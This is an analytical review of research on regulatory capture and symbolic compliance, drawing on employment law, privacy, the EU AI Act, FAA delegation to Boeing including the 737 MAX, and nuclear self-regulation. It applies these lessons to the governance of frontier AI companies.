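Her main case was the American law against discrimination at work. Congress banned discrimination in the Civil Rights Act of 1964 but did not define it clearly, so employers did not know exactly what they had to do. Many responded by creating visible structures such as anti-discrimination policies, equal-opportunity offices and grievance procedures. These spread among organisations until respectable employers were expected to have them. Employment lawyers told their clients that the structures would protect them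 in court, and then made the same argument to judges. Judges, many of whom had represented or helped to run large organisations, began to treat the structures as proof of good faith, and in this way practices that employers had devised became part of the law.

This can happen without anyone planning it. Some of the structures work. Research that Edelman and her colleagues cite found that employers promoted more women and minority employees when they had definite targets and had to answer for missing them. Common measures such as diversity training did little. When an office has no authority, or employees are afraid to use a grievance procedure, compliance is symbolic, meaning that the employer appears to obey the law but behaves much as before.

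*When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) traced the last step, from the workplace to the courts. Judges deferred to employers' structures more often as the structures became more common. They did so even in cases about an employer's intentions. The Supreme Court had made such structures relevant to some harassment claims, but not to those cases.

In a follow-up study, *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015) measured how this deference was related to who won in a sample of 1,024 opinions in federal discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999. They counted a judge as deferring if she used a structure as evidence that the employer had not discriminated, either without examining whether it was adequate or despite strong signs that it wasn't. A judge who examined the structure even briefly did not count as deferring.

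In the district courts, where cases begin, judges deferred in 20 to 30 percent of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s and in more than 35 percent by 1999. In the circuit courts, which hear appeals, the sample contained no deference before 1980, but the rate reached almost 30 percent by the mid-1990s. After controlling for the judge's politics and other factors, each structure that a judge deferred to was associated with a drop of about two-thirds in the employee's odds of winning anything. For an employee with an even chance of winning, that would mean a drop to about one chance in four. A finding that the structure was sound was associated with only a slightly larger drop.

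Judges differed in how closely they examined employers' policies. In *Leopold v. Baccarat* (2000), a woman said her supervisor had harassed her. Her employer's policy told employees to report harassment to their immediate supervisor, in her case the alleged harasser, and offered no guarantee against retaliation. The judge still ruled for the employer, on the ground that "any reasonable policy will do". In a 1986 case, by contrast, a Mississippi power company said it had refused to promote a woman because of its rule against employing relatives. The judge found that the company had not applied the rule to many men whose wives worked there, and ruled for her.

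The figures don't prove that deference caused employees to lose, since a judge may decide for the employer first and cite the policy afterwards. Krieger and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole pattern, because the link between deference and employees losing was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees. It also held in rulings where judges were legally forbidden to draw inferences against the employee. They add that employers learn either way that a policy can win a case whether or not it works. That seems right, but if some judges had already made up their minds, deference itself harmed employees less than the two-thirds figure suggests.

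AI law may produce legal endogeneity faster than employment law did. American judges came to accept grievance procedures as evidence of fairness without any statute telling them to, and the habit took decades to spread. The EU's Code of Practice and the safety frameworks that developers write under California's law already have official standing. Critics can at least argue about these arrangements because they are open, which was not possible while the judges' habit went unnoticed. But in both cases an official still has to check what a company does in practice, and *Leopold* shows what can happen when nobody checks.

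### Two studies of privacy work

Edelman's theory suggests that vague laws favour symbolic compliance. The law professor Kenneth Bamberger and the information scholar Deirdre Mulligan found something more encouraging when they interviewed chief privacy officers at large American companies, some of them technology firms. They published the first results in 2011, and their 2015 book, *Privacy on the Ground*, compared the United States with Germany, France, Spain and Britain.

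Although American privacy law looked weak on paper, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could act against any "unfair or deceptive" practice, and companies could not be sure what it would object to next. The privacy officers said this uncertainty helped them. They could tell their bosses that following a checklist would not keep the company out of trouble, and that someone had to consider customers' expectations while a product was still being designed. Bamberger and Mulligan concluded that open-ended rules, enforced by an active regulator, had given privacy officers more influence. They also found strong privacy officers in Germany, but in France and Spain, where the rules were more detailed, privacy work more often consisted of paperwork.

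For *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), Ari Waldman, another law professor, instead interviewed engineers and other technologists who built products, as well as lawyers who drafted privacy notices. Many of the technologists understood privacy narrowly, for example as giving users a notice or keeping data secure, and it played little part in their designs. In later work, Waldman used Edelman's theory to explain this, arguing that companies had produced privacy policies, assessments, training courses and audit trails that regulators and courts were in danger of mistaking for privacy.

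The two accounts could both be true of the same company. Bamberger and Mulligan chose privacy officers whom others in the field regarded as leaders, so they probably heard from companies that took privacy unusually seriously. Senior officers also have reason to believe that their work makes a difference. Waldman's engineers were closer to the product, but an engineer may not know that a privacy officer rejected the worst version of a feature before he saw it. The studies differ mainly on how far the officer's influence reached within the company, and interviewing only officers or only engineers can't settle that. A researcher would have to follow particular privacy requirements from the officer to the finished product.

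Waldman's evidence is still the more worrying for AI, because a head of safety at a frontier company could sincerely describe a process that the people training the models hardly notice. Bamberger and Mulligan's finding also depends on a regulator that companies take seriously. Without one, an open-ended rule gives a safety officer little to threaten her colleagues with.

### Negotiating the open terms of the EU AI Act

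The AI Act contains many terms that somebody has to define, such as "robustness" and "human oversight". *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers, lawyers and officials might define them. It argues that lawmakers can't remove all the uncertainty in advance and, within limits, shouldn't try. People have to apply a vague requirement to real systems before anyone knows what a sensible version would look like.

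The "bathtub" is a diagram by the sociologist James Coleman. Here, the downward side shows pressure from the law leading companies to change how they design and test their systems. The upward side shows how what companies learn can lead the European Commission to adjust the rules. Bodies in between, including national authorities, standards organisations and the AI Office, interpret the law for companies and pass the companies' experience upwards.

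Deckenbrunnen and colleagues illustrate the process with an imaginary small company that makes recruitment software, which the Act classes as high-risk. The company enters a regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which a public authority advises a firm while it develops and tests a system. The engineers see the software as something to build, the lawyers as something to assess, and the managers as something to run. They don't need to agree on everything, but they need something they can all work on, such as a test plan, a prototype or a set of results. The company might propose a test of whether a human reviewer notices bad recommendations. The authority might reply that the test is too easy, and the company would revise it. After several rounds, the company and the authority would have provisionally settled what "human oversight" means for this software.

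At the end, the company and the authority write a joint report, which other authorities can use, so an interpretation from one negotiation may influence many others.

Deckenbrunnen and colleagues theorise about how such negotiations could go, but did not observe any. The nearest evidence they cite comes from workshops. Open Loop, a programme backed by Meta, tested draft requirements of the Act with more than fifty companies and found several of the requirements unclear or hard to carry out. In a 2025 exercise on human oversight, companies, technical experts and civil-society groups drafted compliance documents together. The participants complained about the vague wording but liked being able to bring in different points of view. But nobody in a workshop faces a fine or a delayed product, so people may be more open than they would be with an enforcement officer.

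The process also closely resembles legal endogeneity. In both accounts the law is vague, companies devise ways to comply, and officials adopt some of what the companies devised. Edelman saw employers hollowing out a law this way, while Deckenbrunnen and colleagues see a chance for officials to learn. They do warn that companies often know more than the authorities and can send more people to standards meetings. Companies may also push for whatever is easiest to build or sell, which could reduce compliance to box-ticking. Their main remedy is to keep standards flexible and to record each side's views and test results in shared technical systems, so that changes and disagreements stay visible.

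Flexibility alone won't prevent symbolic compliance, which Edelman found among employers who had plenty of flexibility. The records could help, but only if they show whether a safeguard worked and someone with no stake in the answer reads them. If a joint report records that the recruitment company has a procedure for human oversight, but not how many bad recommendations the reviewers caught, the next authority to rely on it will be in the same position as the judge in *Leopold*.

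Frontier companies will mostly negotiate elsewhere, through the Code of Practice, its taskforce of signatories and their private dialogues with the AI Office. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues point out that the Office enforces the rules for general-purpose models, gives guidance, helps to develop codes of practice and reports what it has learned to the Commission. These jobs can conflict, because an official who has spent a year agreeing with a company on what counts as adequate security may later have to decide whether that company's security was adequate. She will know the subject better than anyone else in government, but she will be judging her own advice.

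## Field studies of aviation and nuclear safety regulators

The FAA, the US aviation regulator, must certify that each new American airliner design meets safety rules before the aircraft can carry passengers. It lets experienced engineers employed by Boeing and other manufacturers do most of the checking on its behalf. Congress first allowed this kind of delegated oversight in the 1920s.

John Downer, a sociologist of technology, tried to explain in *Watching the Watchmaker* (2009) why a safety regulator would accept such an arrangement. He published a journal version as *Trust and technology* (2010). He worked from official reports, engineering guidance and correspondence with aviation engineers. He quotes engineers and officials at length but doesn't report sitting in on their meetings, so his evidence is stronger on how they understand the system than on how they made any particular decision.

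### The bird-strike test

Before the FAA approves a jet engine, testers run it at high speed and fire birds into it from a cannon. The regulations specify the birds' weight, number and speed. They also require the birds to hit the engine where it is most vulnerable, so someone has to decide where that is.

On most modern engines, a bird does the most damage when it hits the front edge of a fan blade. But a heavier or faster bird may put the greatest stress on the root of the blade, and on some wide blades the worst damage may occur at the rear tip. This complicates the choice of test speed. The FAA requires 200 knots, roughly an aircraft's speed at take-off and landing. Critics wanted 250 knots, the legal limit below 10,000 feet, because they thought a faster bird would make the test harder. The FAA replied that it would make the test easier, because at 200 knots the blade was more likely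 to absorb the largest slice of bird at the worst angle. The pilots' association doubted that anyone had proved this.

The FAA could write 250 knots into the rule, but engineers would still disagree about whether the change made engines safer. To settle that, they would have to combine uncertain research from materials science, statistics and ornithology, and at some point use their judgement. The speed is only one condition of one test of one part of an aircraft. According to Downer, people in the industry generally recognise that following all the rules and passing all the tests does not guarantee a safe aircraft.

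### Judging the people who build aircraft

Good judgement of this kind depends on what Downer calls tacit knowledge, the know-how that people get from working closely with something and can't fully write down. Boeing's engineers have it and the FAA's staff mostly don't. Downer thinks even unlimited money would not close the gap, because officials who don't build aircraft can't become as familiar with them as the people who do.

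So the FAA judges the people instead. It tries to choose competent, honest engineers to act for it, called designees, who usually have 15 to 20 years' experience. FAA staff know enough to follow an argument between designers, even if they could not design a wing, and they hear the industry's gossip. If respected engineers have serious doubts about a system or the team building it, Downer expects the FAA to notice. He calls this second-order regulation and finds it in other industries too. A British defence official said that one company could have some groups fit for safety-critical work and others he wouldn't trust to program a fruit machine.

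Gossip can be useful to regulators, but it is unreliable. *Aircraft Certification* (Mead 1993), testimony to Congress from its auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), describes an example from the early 1990s. An FAA expert heard from someone in the industry that Boeing's proposed design for the 777 left out "crack stoppers", devices that keep cracks in the fuselage from growing to a dangerous size. He intervened, and by his account Boeing began reviewing its tests. The FAA engineer in charge had not consulted him because she saw no problem.

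Mead also gave the counts behind Downer's figures for the growth of delegation. Between 1980 and 1992, the number of designees working on new large aircraft rose from 299 to 1,287, while the number of FAA certification engineers and test pilots rose from 89 to 117. The ratio of designees to FAA staff therefore grew from about 3:1 to 11:1. An internal FAA study found that the agency had delegated 95 percent of the certification work on the Boeing 747-400, which it certified in 1989. Staff estimated that the share had been 70 to 75 percent in the early 1980s.

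Downer, in a passage based on an internal FAA review from 1989, reports an estimate that the FAA delegated 75 to 95 percent of test plans for the 747-400's advanced computer systems. It delegated less in familiar fields such as aircraft structures. FAA engineers did not understand the flight management system, which handles navigation and monitors other systems, so they let Boeing's designees approve all of it. By 2004, according to GAO, about 13,600 designees of all kinds, including those who give pilots medical examinations, performed 90 percent of certification activities.

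These numbers fit Downer's explanation, but they also fit the more ordinary explanation that the FAA neglected its staff. Mead reported that only one of the 12 engineers who approved aircraft software in the agency's two main offices had taken a software course between 1990 and 1992. In the Seattle branch that dealt with electrical and software systems, the share of engineers with at least six years' certification experience fell from 58 percent in 1987 to about 17 percent in 1993. The agency had found that it needed 23 in-house specialists but employed eight.

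No regulator will know a Boeing aircraft as well as Boeing does, but the FAA's knowledge had fallen further behind than it needed to. The FAA could also take back some of the work it had delegated. After GAO's *Aircraft Certification* (1993), the report on which Mead based his testimony, the FAA issued guidance on which functions its own staff had to carry out.

The Aerospace Industries Association, which represents manufacturers, recommended wider use of designees in *Maintaining a Strong Federal Aviation Administration* (1989), partly because it would cost the government little. An internal FAA review that year concluded that the agency was already delegating as much as it could properly manage.

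### Capture and shared interests

A designee answers to the FAA but is paid by the manufacturer, which looks like an obvious route to regulatory capture. Downer quotes an FAA veteran who said of the industry that "they really own the FAA". But he thinks capture is an incomplete description, because it assumes that the industry's interests can be told apart from the public's, and people at Boeing also want to avoid crashes.

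The history of the DC-10 supports Downer's argument. After a series of accidents in the 1970s and 1980s, TWA ran full-page advertisements saying that it owned none of these aircraft. Airlines cancelled their options to buy more, few bought the next model, and the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, eventually had to merge with Boeing. The sociologist Charles Perrow, whom Downer cites, observed that air crashes have visible and immediate victims, some of whom may be influential. Engineers also know that their own families will fly on the planes they build.

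Downer adds that the FAA would depend on the manufacturers' knowledge however it organised the relationship. A separate government body with the same expertise would have to duplicate much of the industry.

He admits several weaknesses in the argument from shared interests. A manufacturer may stake the whole company on a new aircraft, and it is hard to believe that this never affects the risks it accepts. An engineer who helped build a system is unlikely to judge it impartially. And if self-interest were enough to make aircraft safe, the FAA would be unnecessary.

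Relying on insiders also limits the questions regulators ask. By the usual estimate, the impact is survivable in about 80 percent of American airline accidents, and many who die in those accidents die from fire, smoke or fumes. Campaigners have therefore asked for smoke hoods, sprinklers and backward-facing seats. Airlines dislike the cost and fear that such measures would put off passengers, and the FAA finds it hard to argue for them because it defines a safe aircraft as one that doesn't crash. Downer also objects that the FAA tells the public little about designees and presents certification as objective measurement, which keeps people out of a debate about the manufacturers' incentives that they could easily follow.

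Boeing controlled the 777's tests from beginning to end, and The Seattle Times' *Is The Faa Up To The Job?* (1995) warned that shared interests might fail if commercial need or hasty development overrode safety.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which affected its stability in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor, which gave false readings on both flights, and the software repeatedly forced the nose down until the pilots lost control.

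*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) followed an 18-month investigation by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, but they drew much of their evidence from Boeing and FAA records.

Boeing had not told the FAA that, on most of the fleet, the light warning pilots that the aircraft's two sensors disagreed did not work. It had also not shared the result of a simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS activating by mistake, a condition he found "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. The committee acknowledges that no rule required Boeing to share this result.

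*New York Times* reporters found that the FAA eventually handed approval of MCAS to Boeing. Later reporting by the newspaper, summarised in the blog post *Regulatory delegation at the FAA*, found that the agency never fully analysed the system. Boeing made MCAS more aggressive late in development and did not submit the changes to the FAA in a safety assessment.

The designees did not correct this. In 2013, according to the committee, one agreed to a plan to avoid closer certification and extra pilot training by describing MCAS as part of an existing function. In 2016, a designee raised concerns within Boeing about repeated MCAS activation and faulty sensor data, the problems that later caused both crashes. Boeing employees dismissed some of the concerns or failed to investigate them thoroughly, and the designee did not report them to the FAA. Some designees also reported undue pressure in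 an internal survey that year.

The committee calls all this regulatory capture. Its best evidence comes from other decisions about Boeing aircraft, in which FAA managers overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request. These cases come closer than delegation to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard, because there is a record of what the experts had decided before Boeing intervened. In a draft survey of the FAA's safety staff, 43 percent of respondents thought the agency delegated too much, and 49 percent believed that safety concerns would not be addressed.

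Boeing and the FAA both suggested after the 737 MAX crashes that the aircraft's certification had complied with the regulations, which supports Downer's point that a compliant aircraft can be unsafe. But the case also weakens his account, because he expected engineers' serious doubts to reach the FAA, and in 2016 the doubts that mattered did not.

A change in the system may help to explain this. The FAA used to appoint designees individually, but from 2009 it authorised Boeing as an organisation, and Boeing chose and managed the engineers who represented the FAA. Second-order regulation can hardly work if the company decides whom the regulator should trust. The crashes are therefore a poor test of the older system, though they are good evidence against relying on shared interests. Boeing stood to lose enormously from a crash, but that was only a possibility, and it already faced competition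 from Airbus's new A320neo.

Delegation can also fail when nobody conceals anything. After lithium batteries caught fire in Boeing's 787, accident investigators cited by AVweb found that FAA certification staff had not realised that a short circuit in one cell could make the whole battery overheat, so they had not required a test for it.

Weeks before the first MAX crash, Congress passed a law that widened delegation. It required the FAA to hand over responsibility for certifying almost every aspect of a new aircraft at the outset, and it made it harder for the agency to take that work back. A former FAA lawyer told the *New York Times* that the act "mandated regulatory capture". Legislators had drawn on a report that Boeing wrote.

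Congress partly reversed course in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers now have to disclose safety-critical information, and the FAA has to approve the individual engineers who act on its behalf. The act bars managers from interfering with those engineers, and it restricts delegation on critical new features until the FAA has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react.

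An expert panel required by the act reported in 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its designees, which reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still affect the designees' pay and job security. In 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's authority for another three years. It also let Boeing resume issuing some of the certificates that individual MAX and 787 aircraft need before delivery. The FAA had withdrawn that power for the MAX after the crashes and for the 787 after production problems.

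### Inspectors from the nuclear industry

American nuclear companies built a different kind of self-policing after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. They created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects power plants with teams that include staff from rival plants. The political scientist Joseph Rees studied INPO for *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), named for the companies' belief that another serious accident at any plant could end the whole industry.

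Rees found that INPO, which can't fine a company or close its plant, relied on embarrassment instead. Its president would show the companies' chief executives the latest ratings, with each company named, while the heads of badly run plants sat among their peers. The companies could discuss their problems with each other fairly freely because most were local monopolies that did not compete for customers.

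INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the plant's management resisted. In 1987 the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its criticisms to the company's board, and senior executives left. Rees concluded that peer pressure worked because companies knew that a regulator with real powers backed it.

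Japan's nuclear regulators had formal powers too, but failed to use them. The parliamentary commission that investigated the 2011 Fukushima disaster called it man-made and blamed collusion among the government, the regulators and the plant's operator, TEPCO. The main safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Regulators and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity, yet the regulators did not force the company to act. Earlier, a regulatory body had told operators they need not plan for a long power failure, then asked them to write the justification for that decision.

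The Japanese regulators knew about the tsunami risk, so their failure was not mainly a lack of technical knowledge. Regulatory capture therefore explains Fukushima better than Downer's account of why regulators defer to experts.

### Why aircraft are easier to know than reactors

Even without collusion, a nuclear regulator has a harder job than the FAA, as Downer (2017), in *The Aviation Paradox*, explains. Regulators expect a safety-critical aircraft system to run for a billion hours on average before it fails. Testing one copy for that long would take 114,000 years. Engineers get round this by fitting spare parts and multiplying probabilities. If each of two engines has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on a flight, the chance that both fail is

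0.0001 × 0.0001 = 0.00000001

or 1 in 100 million. But the calculation assumes that the failures are independent, and birds fly in flocks. Suppose that one engine failure in every hundred has a cause that also stops the other engine. The chance of losing both rises to about 1 in a million, a hundred times worse, and no practicable test would reveal the mistake.

Calculations like this should not be able to predict an aircraft's reliability, yet airliners turn out about as reliable as the FAA says. Downer argues that this is because the FAA really relies on the record of earlier aircraft. Airliners change slowly, and manufacturers waited for decades of military use before adopting electronic flight controls and composite materials. Manufacturers also learn from accidents. Airliners have oval windows because two Comets broke up in the 1950s after cracks formed at the corners of their square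 ones. Millions of flights on similar designs then show whether the lessons were right.

Concorde lacked such a record because its design was unusual. It made only about 50,000 flights in 27 years, so its single fatal crash gave it a fatal accident rate at least ten times that of ordinary airliners.

Reactors are closer to Concorde, because only about 400 were operating in 2011, of many designs, and builders adapt each one to its site. After each disaster, experts elsewhere say that their own plants are different. The small number of reactors also limits what anyone can conclude from INPO's success. Downer cites an estimate of one serious meltdown in every 3,000 years of reactor operation. At that rate, America's roughly 100 reactors would have one about every 30 years, so the 15 years without one before Rees's book appeared don't show that INPO had made reactors safer.

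Downer's later paper also helps explain the failures of delegation in aviation. MCAS was a new feature on a design from the 1960s, and the 787's batteries were new too. In both cases the FAA was relying on the engineers' experience with earlier aircraft, which was least useful for the parts that were new.

### Which conditions frontier AI meets

Delegation worked best in aviation, where engineers had a long operating record and stable designs. In the nuclear industry, it also depended on pressure from peers. Both industries needed a regulator that could withdraw its trust. Frontier AI only partly meets these conditions.

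AI companies have an operating record, since huge numbers of people use their models every day. The companies can learn a lot from it about common failures, but much less about rare catastrophes. The record also goes out of date quickly. Successive models may share much of their underlying design, but companies release a new one because it can do things the last one couldn't, and the old model's record is of little use for judging those new abilities.

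Peer pressure is more plausible, because the researchers who build frontier models form a small community and often move between companies. A regulator that talked to them could learn which safety teams their colleagues respect. But the companies compete much harder than the nuclear operators did, and a company that admits a weakness may help a rival. Their joint body, the Frontier Model Forum, began as a place to share safety research and good practice, and its founders did not give it INPO's job of inspecting members and ranking them in front of each other.

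A regulator's power to withdraw trust from a company depends on where the company operates. Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can restrict a general-purpose model or take it off the market, and can also fine its provider. The United States has no general federal licence for releasing a frontier model, so its government has no approval to suspend, whereas the FAA can ground an aircraft. Congress could create a licence by statute, but a statute can't supply a long record or a stable design.

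The 2020 aviation law suggests that a regulator should delegate familiar work and check critical new features itself. A frontier AI regulator that followed this approach would have to do most of the difficult work itself, and would need far more technical staff than an agency that mainly judges whom to trust.

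## Interviews with people who make AI policy and AI products

Much of the contact between AI companies and officials happens in private, so researchers usually have to ask people about it. In January and February 2024, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 online interviews about industry influence for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). One was a group interview, so they spoke to more than 17 people.

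Wei and colleagues found the interviewees through lists of AI policy experts, web searches and personal referrals, and tried to include people of different backgrounds and political views. Two of the interviews were with people from government, a current and a former congressional staffer. Five were with researchers. The other ten were with people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, six in the United States, three in the EU and one in Britain. They did not approach anyone who then worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviews therefore show how people outside the companies, and mostly outside government, saw the companies' influence.

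The interviewer first asked what AI regulation should achieve, which industry groups were trying to influence it and what those groups wanted. The interviewer then showed a table of ways an industry can influence policy and asked what was missing and which ways mattered most in AI at the time. The table below lists some of these ways and the number of interviews in which experts picked out each one.

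| Channel | What companies do | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby, testify and meet policymakers | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund or promote researchers whom policymakers listen to | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold information or release it selectively | 9 |
| Status (a form of cultural capture) | Benefit from policymakers' regard for technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
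| Donations and gifts | Give to campaigns or officials | 4 |
| Information overload | Send more material than officials can assess | 1 |

Interviewees gave examples of agenda-setting, such as companies warning policymakers that regulation would make America lose its race with China, and holding workshops on which risks deserved attention. One said that companies like to fight "in the technical weeds", and compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics. Examples of advocacy included dinners and private meetings, which elected officials find hard to refuse because refusing looks like a snub. One interviewee described how academic capture can work without changing any researcher's mind: a company can give money and a platform to people who already sincerely agree with it. Many interviewees also thought that companies were influencing the media, for example by paying for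 sponsored articles, though many outlets can also be hostile to the industry.

Most of the interviewees who discussed policy outcomes feared that the companies would face weak rules or none. Under Stigler's theory, established firms should want rules that keep out competitors, but only three interviewees discussed the use of AI policy to affect competition. One of them thought such rules were irrelevant when training a model could cost a billion dollars. Another thought that companies had no use for such rules yet because they had not turned their models into a successful business.

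### Why the number of mentions doesn't measure influence

The table records which channels the interviewees thought important. It doesn't show that agenda-setting is the companies' most powerful tool, because a company can use a channel constantly without getting anything for it. Nearly all the interviewees named agenda-setting, but most did not believe that the companies had captured American AI policy.

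The categories also differ in breadth. Agenda-setting includes everything from the argument about China to the choice of a fairness measure, while a campaign donation is one kind of act. A broader category will get more mentions regardless of how much effect it has.

The 17 experts work in the same field, read the same news and go to many of the same events, so their accounts are not independent. For example, two of them separately brought up Cédric O, a former senior French official who co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption in the EU AI Act that would have benefited it, but both may have known about this from the press. His case also shows how a channel that few companies use could matter a great deal, because a single well-connected person might change an important clause.

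Information overload probably scored low for a different reason. Wagner describes it in agencies that must work through every comment on a draft rule, and in early 2024 American agencies had hardly begun to write rules for general-purpose AI. The one interviewee who mentioned it was thinking of comments on a voluntary framework.

### What has happened since early 2024

Some of what the interviewees said has held up. They worried that companies' own policies, such as the Responsible Scaling Policy that Anthropic published in 2023, would set the agenda for regulation. The new laws in California and New York require large developers to publish similar documents. One would expect such laws if the interviewees were right about agenda-setting, but also if legislators thought the companies' policies sensible and made them compulsory.

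Other parts of the study are out of date. By 2026 the companies were selling their models to the public and to the Department of War, so the lack of a successful business is no longer a reason for them not to seek protection from competitors. The interviewees also said little about enforcement, probably because no government they discussed was yet enforcing rules on general-purpose AI, as the European Commission now does. Several interviewees expected more officials to move to the companies once there were laws to interpret, and a researcher could now check whether this has happened.

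No interviewee thought that companies were trying to change which public bodies would govern AI. Wei and colleagues had listed this as a possible form of capture, with a poor federal policy that overrides state laws as one example. Anyone repeating the interviews would have to ask about Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws, though the order alone doesn't show that companies asked for it.

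The study works best as a baseline from just before most of the current rules took effect. Wei and colleagues warn against using it to predict what companies will do once regulation matures.

### Research on staff inside the companies

Far more researchers have interviewed people who build AI products. Many of the interviewees work on what the industry calls responsible AI, which covers fairness, privacy, transparency, safety and similar concerns. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 peer-reviewed studies published up to August 2025. The earliest two appeared in 2019, and 49 came out in 2024. All nine reviewers had written studies that met the criteria for the review, so they know the field well but were partly assessing their own work. Five of them work at Microsoft Research, so they were also assessing research on the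 industry that employs them.

The studies cover large technology companies, startups, and firms in fields such as healthcare and finance. They focus on machine-learning engineers, responsible-AI specialists and people who study how customers use a product. Lawyers, policy staff, compliance officers and executives appear less often, although they are the most likely to deal with a regulator. Most of the research is Western, but the review gives conflicting figures for the share of papers that include Americans (80 percent in one passage and 38 percent in another). Interviews were the main method in 106 papers, while only three used contextual inquiry, in which a researcher observes and questions people as they work.

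Deng and colleagues found real changes over the six years. In the early studies, a few enthusiasts checked their models for bias on their own initiative, and many developers had never thought about it. Later studies describe specialised jobs, internal policies and routine tests. But more than 120 of the 161 papers, old and new, report that companies give this work lower priority than other AI development.

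In their review, Deng and colleagues conclude that symbolic compliance, the pattern Edelman found in employment law, "may already be emerging" in responsible AI. Many practitioners feared that their work was becoming a box-ticking exercise because they had too little time to do it properly. Studies of finance, healthcare and hiring found companies that formally required fairness tests but rarely gave anyone the support or expertise to carry them out. The conclusion seems fair, though practitioners' complaints about wasted effort are weaker evidence than a measurement of whether the products improved.

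Several studies also found that companies act before a law takes effect. When managers expected regulation, they wrote internal policies, created responsible-AI jobs and paid for reviews. Staff encouraged this by citing the coming EU AI Act when they asked for money. Much of this evidence comes from the staff, who may overestimate how persuasive they were. If they are right, though, early action could speed up legal endogeneity, because when officials decide what a vague duty requires, companies will already have procedures to show them.

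Very little of this applies directly to frontier companies. Deng and colleagues don't report how many of the studies cover frontier developers or contacts between companies and officials. They say that most of the papers concern older kinds of machine learning, and they call for research inside OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind and on the staff who deal with oversight bodies. The few papers they describe that touch on officials do so indirectly. In one, practitioners worked on a set of compliance tools with policy experts, some of whom had helped draft the AI Act. In another, Khan and colleagues asked both lawmakers and practitioners for their views on AI ethics.

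The review would also have missed studies based only on interviews with regulators, because it excluded studies that involved no industry practitioners. The review therefore can't show how much research of that kind exists. It would probably have excluded Wei and colleagues' interviews too.

### Ethics teams with little power

*Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) shows in more detail how the prospect of regulation affects a company internally. It draws on interviews conducted between February and July 2023 with 26 people in the United States who had recently worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies. Half of them worked for social media companies and half for companies that sell to other businesses.

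These people could usually measure a problem but seldom get anyone to fix it. Some had built a fairness measure into the system their company used to test new features, so that every engineer would see the result. "Getting it included is one thing, having people take action on it is another," one said. Another, who joined a major product three months before its launch, was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think."

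They got results when they could present an ethical problem as a legal risk, a product defect or a public-relations crisis. Legal risk was the most effective. One interviewee explained that if a single lawyer said a regulation required something, this would "override any amount of executive disgruntlement and disagreement". Bamberger and Mulligan had heard much the same from privacy officers.

But the same argument narrowed the ethics teams' work. One interviewee had worked on making AI systems easier for users to understand until the team moved to legal compliance. Another said it was virtually impossible to get a fairness problem fixed if it carried no legal risk and the fix would clearly hurt the product. Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics", after the software industry's habit of releasing the simplest product that works.

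They then use Edelman's theory to argue that company practices will shape AI law. This is their interpretation of the findings, and they overstate it when they call it "clear" that AI policy is subject to legal endogeneity. They did not seek out companies' legal or policy staff, and they report no interviews with regulators or judges. Their evidence concerns the first stage of Edelman's process, in which a company decides what compliance will look like. Edelman used court opinions to show that judges later accepted employers' structures, but the 26 interviews could not show whether officials accept AI companies' practices in the same way.

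### Two European studies

For *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK from their own networks. The interviewees worked in areas such as cybersecurity, data analysis, marketing and customer support, and none was a machine-learning engineer. The interviews were about trustworthy AI in general but touched on the EU AI Act. Five people said they were confused about what the Act would mean for them, and 11 complained of a lack of standards written for AI.

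Ten of the 15 said they had to take other companies' compliance on faith. This matters for frontier companies because businesses that build on their models can't easily inspect them. Asking the same people again in a few years would be a simple way to check whether the Act's duty to inform such businesses has helped. Two interviewees also said that auditors were under financial pressure to approve what they checked. Two people from a convenience sample can't show how common this pressure is, but their accounts are a reason to ask who pays the external auditors that six American companies have promised to hire.

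Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues sent European experts two rounds of written questionnaires in 2024 for *Governing rapid technological change* (2025). They invited 203 people, and 29 answered, 12 of them in both rounds. Most respondents were academics or worked for think tanks and other non-governmental organisations. Five policymakers from the European Commission and Parliament answered each round, but only two people from industry answered the first and one the second.

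The experts rated how likely, desirable or important various policies were and explained their answers. They largely agreed that how authorities implement and enforce European AI rules will matter more than the rules' scope or technical detail in keeping them useful as the technology changes. They also thought some of the policies they most wanted, such as a greater role for citizens, were less likely to happen.

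Ojanen and colleagues designed the exercise to bring out disagreements, which makes the agreement on enforcement more striking. However, the response rate was low and the panel included hardly anyone from industry, so the exercise is a poor guide to what the companies think. Its forecasts support the case for studying enforcement, but they can't show how enforcement works.

### What interviews can miss

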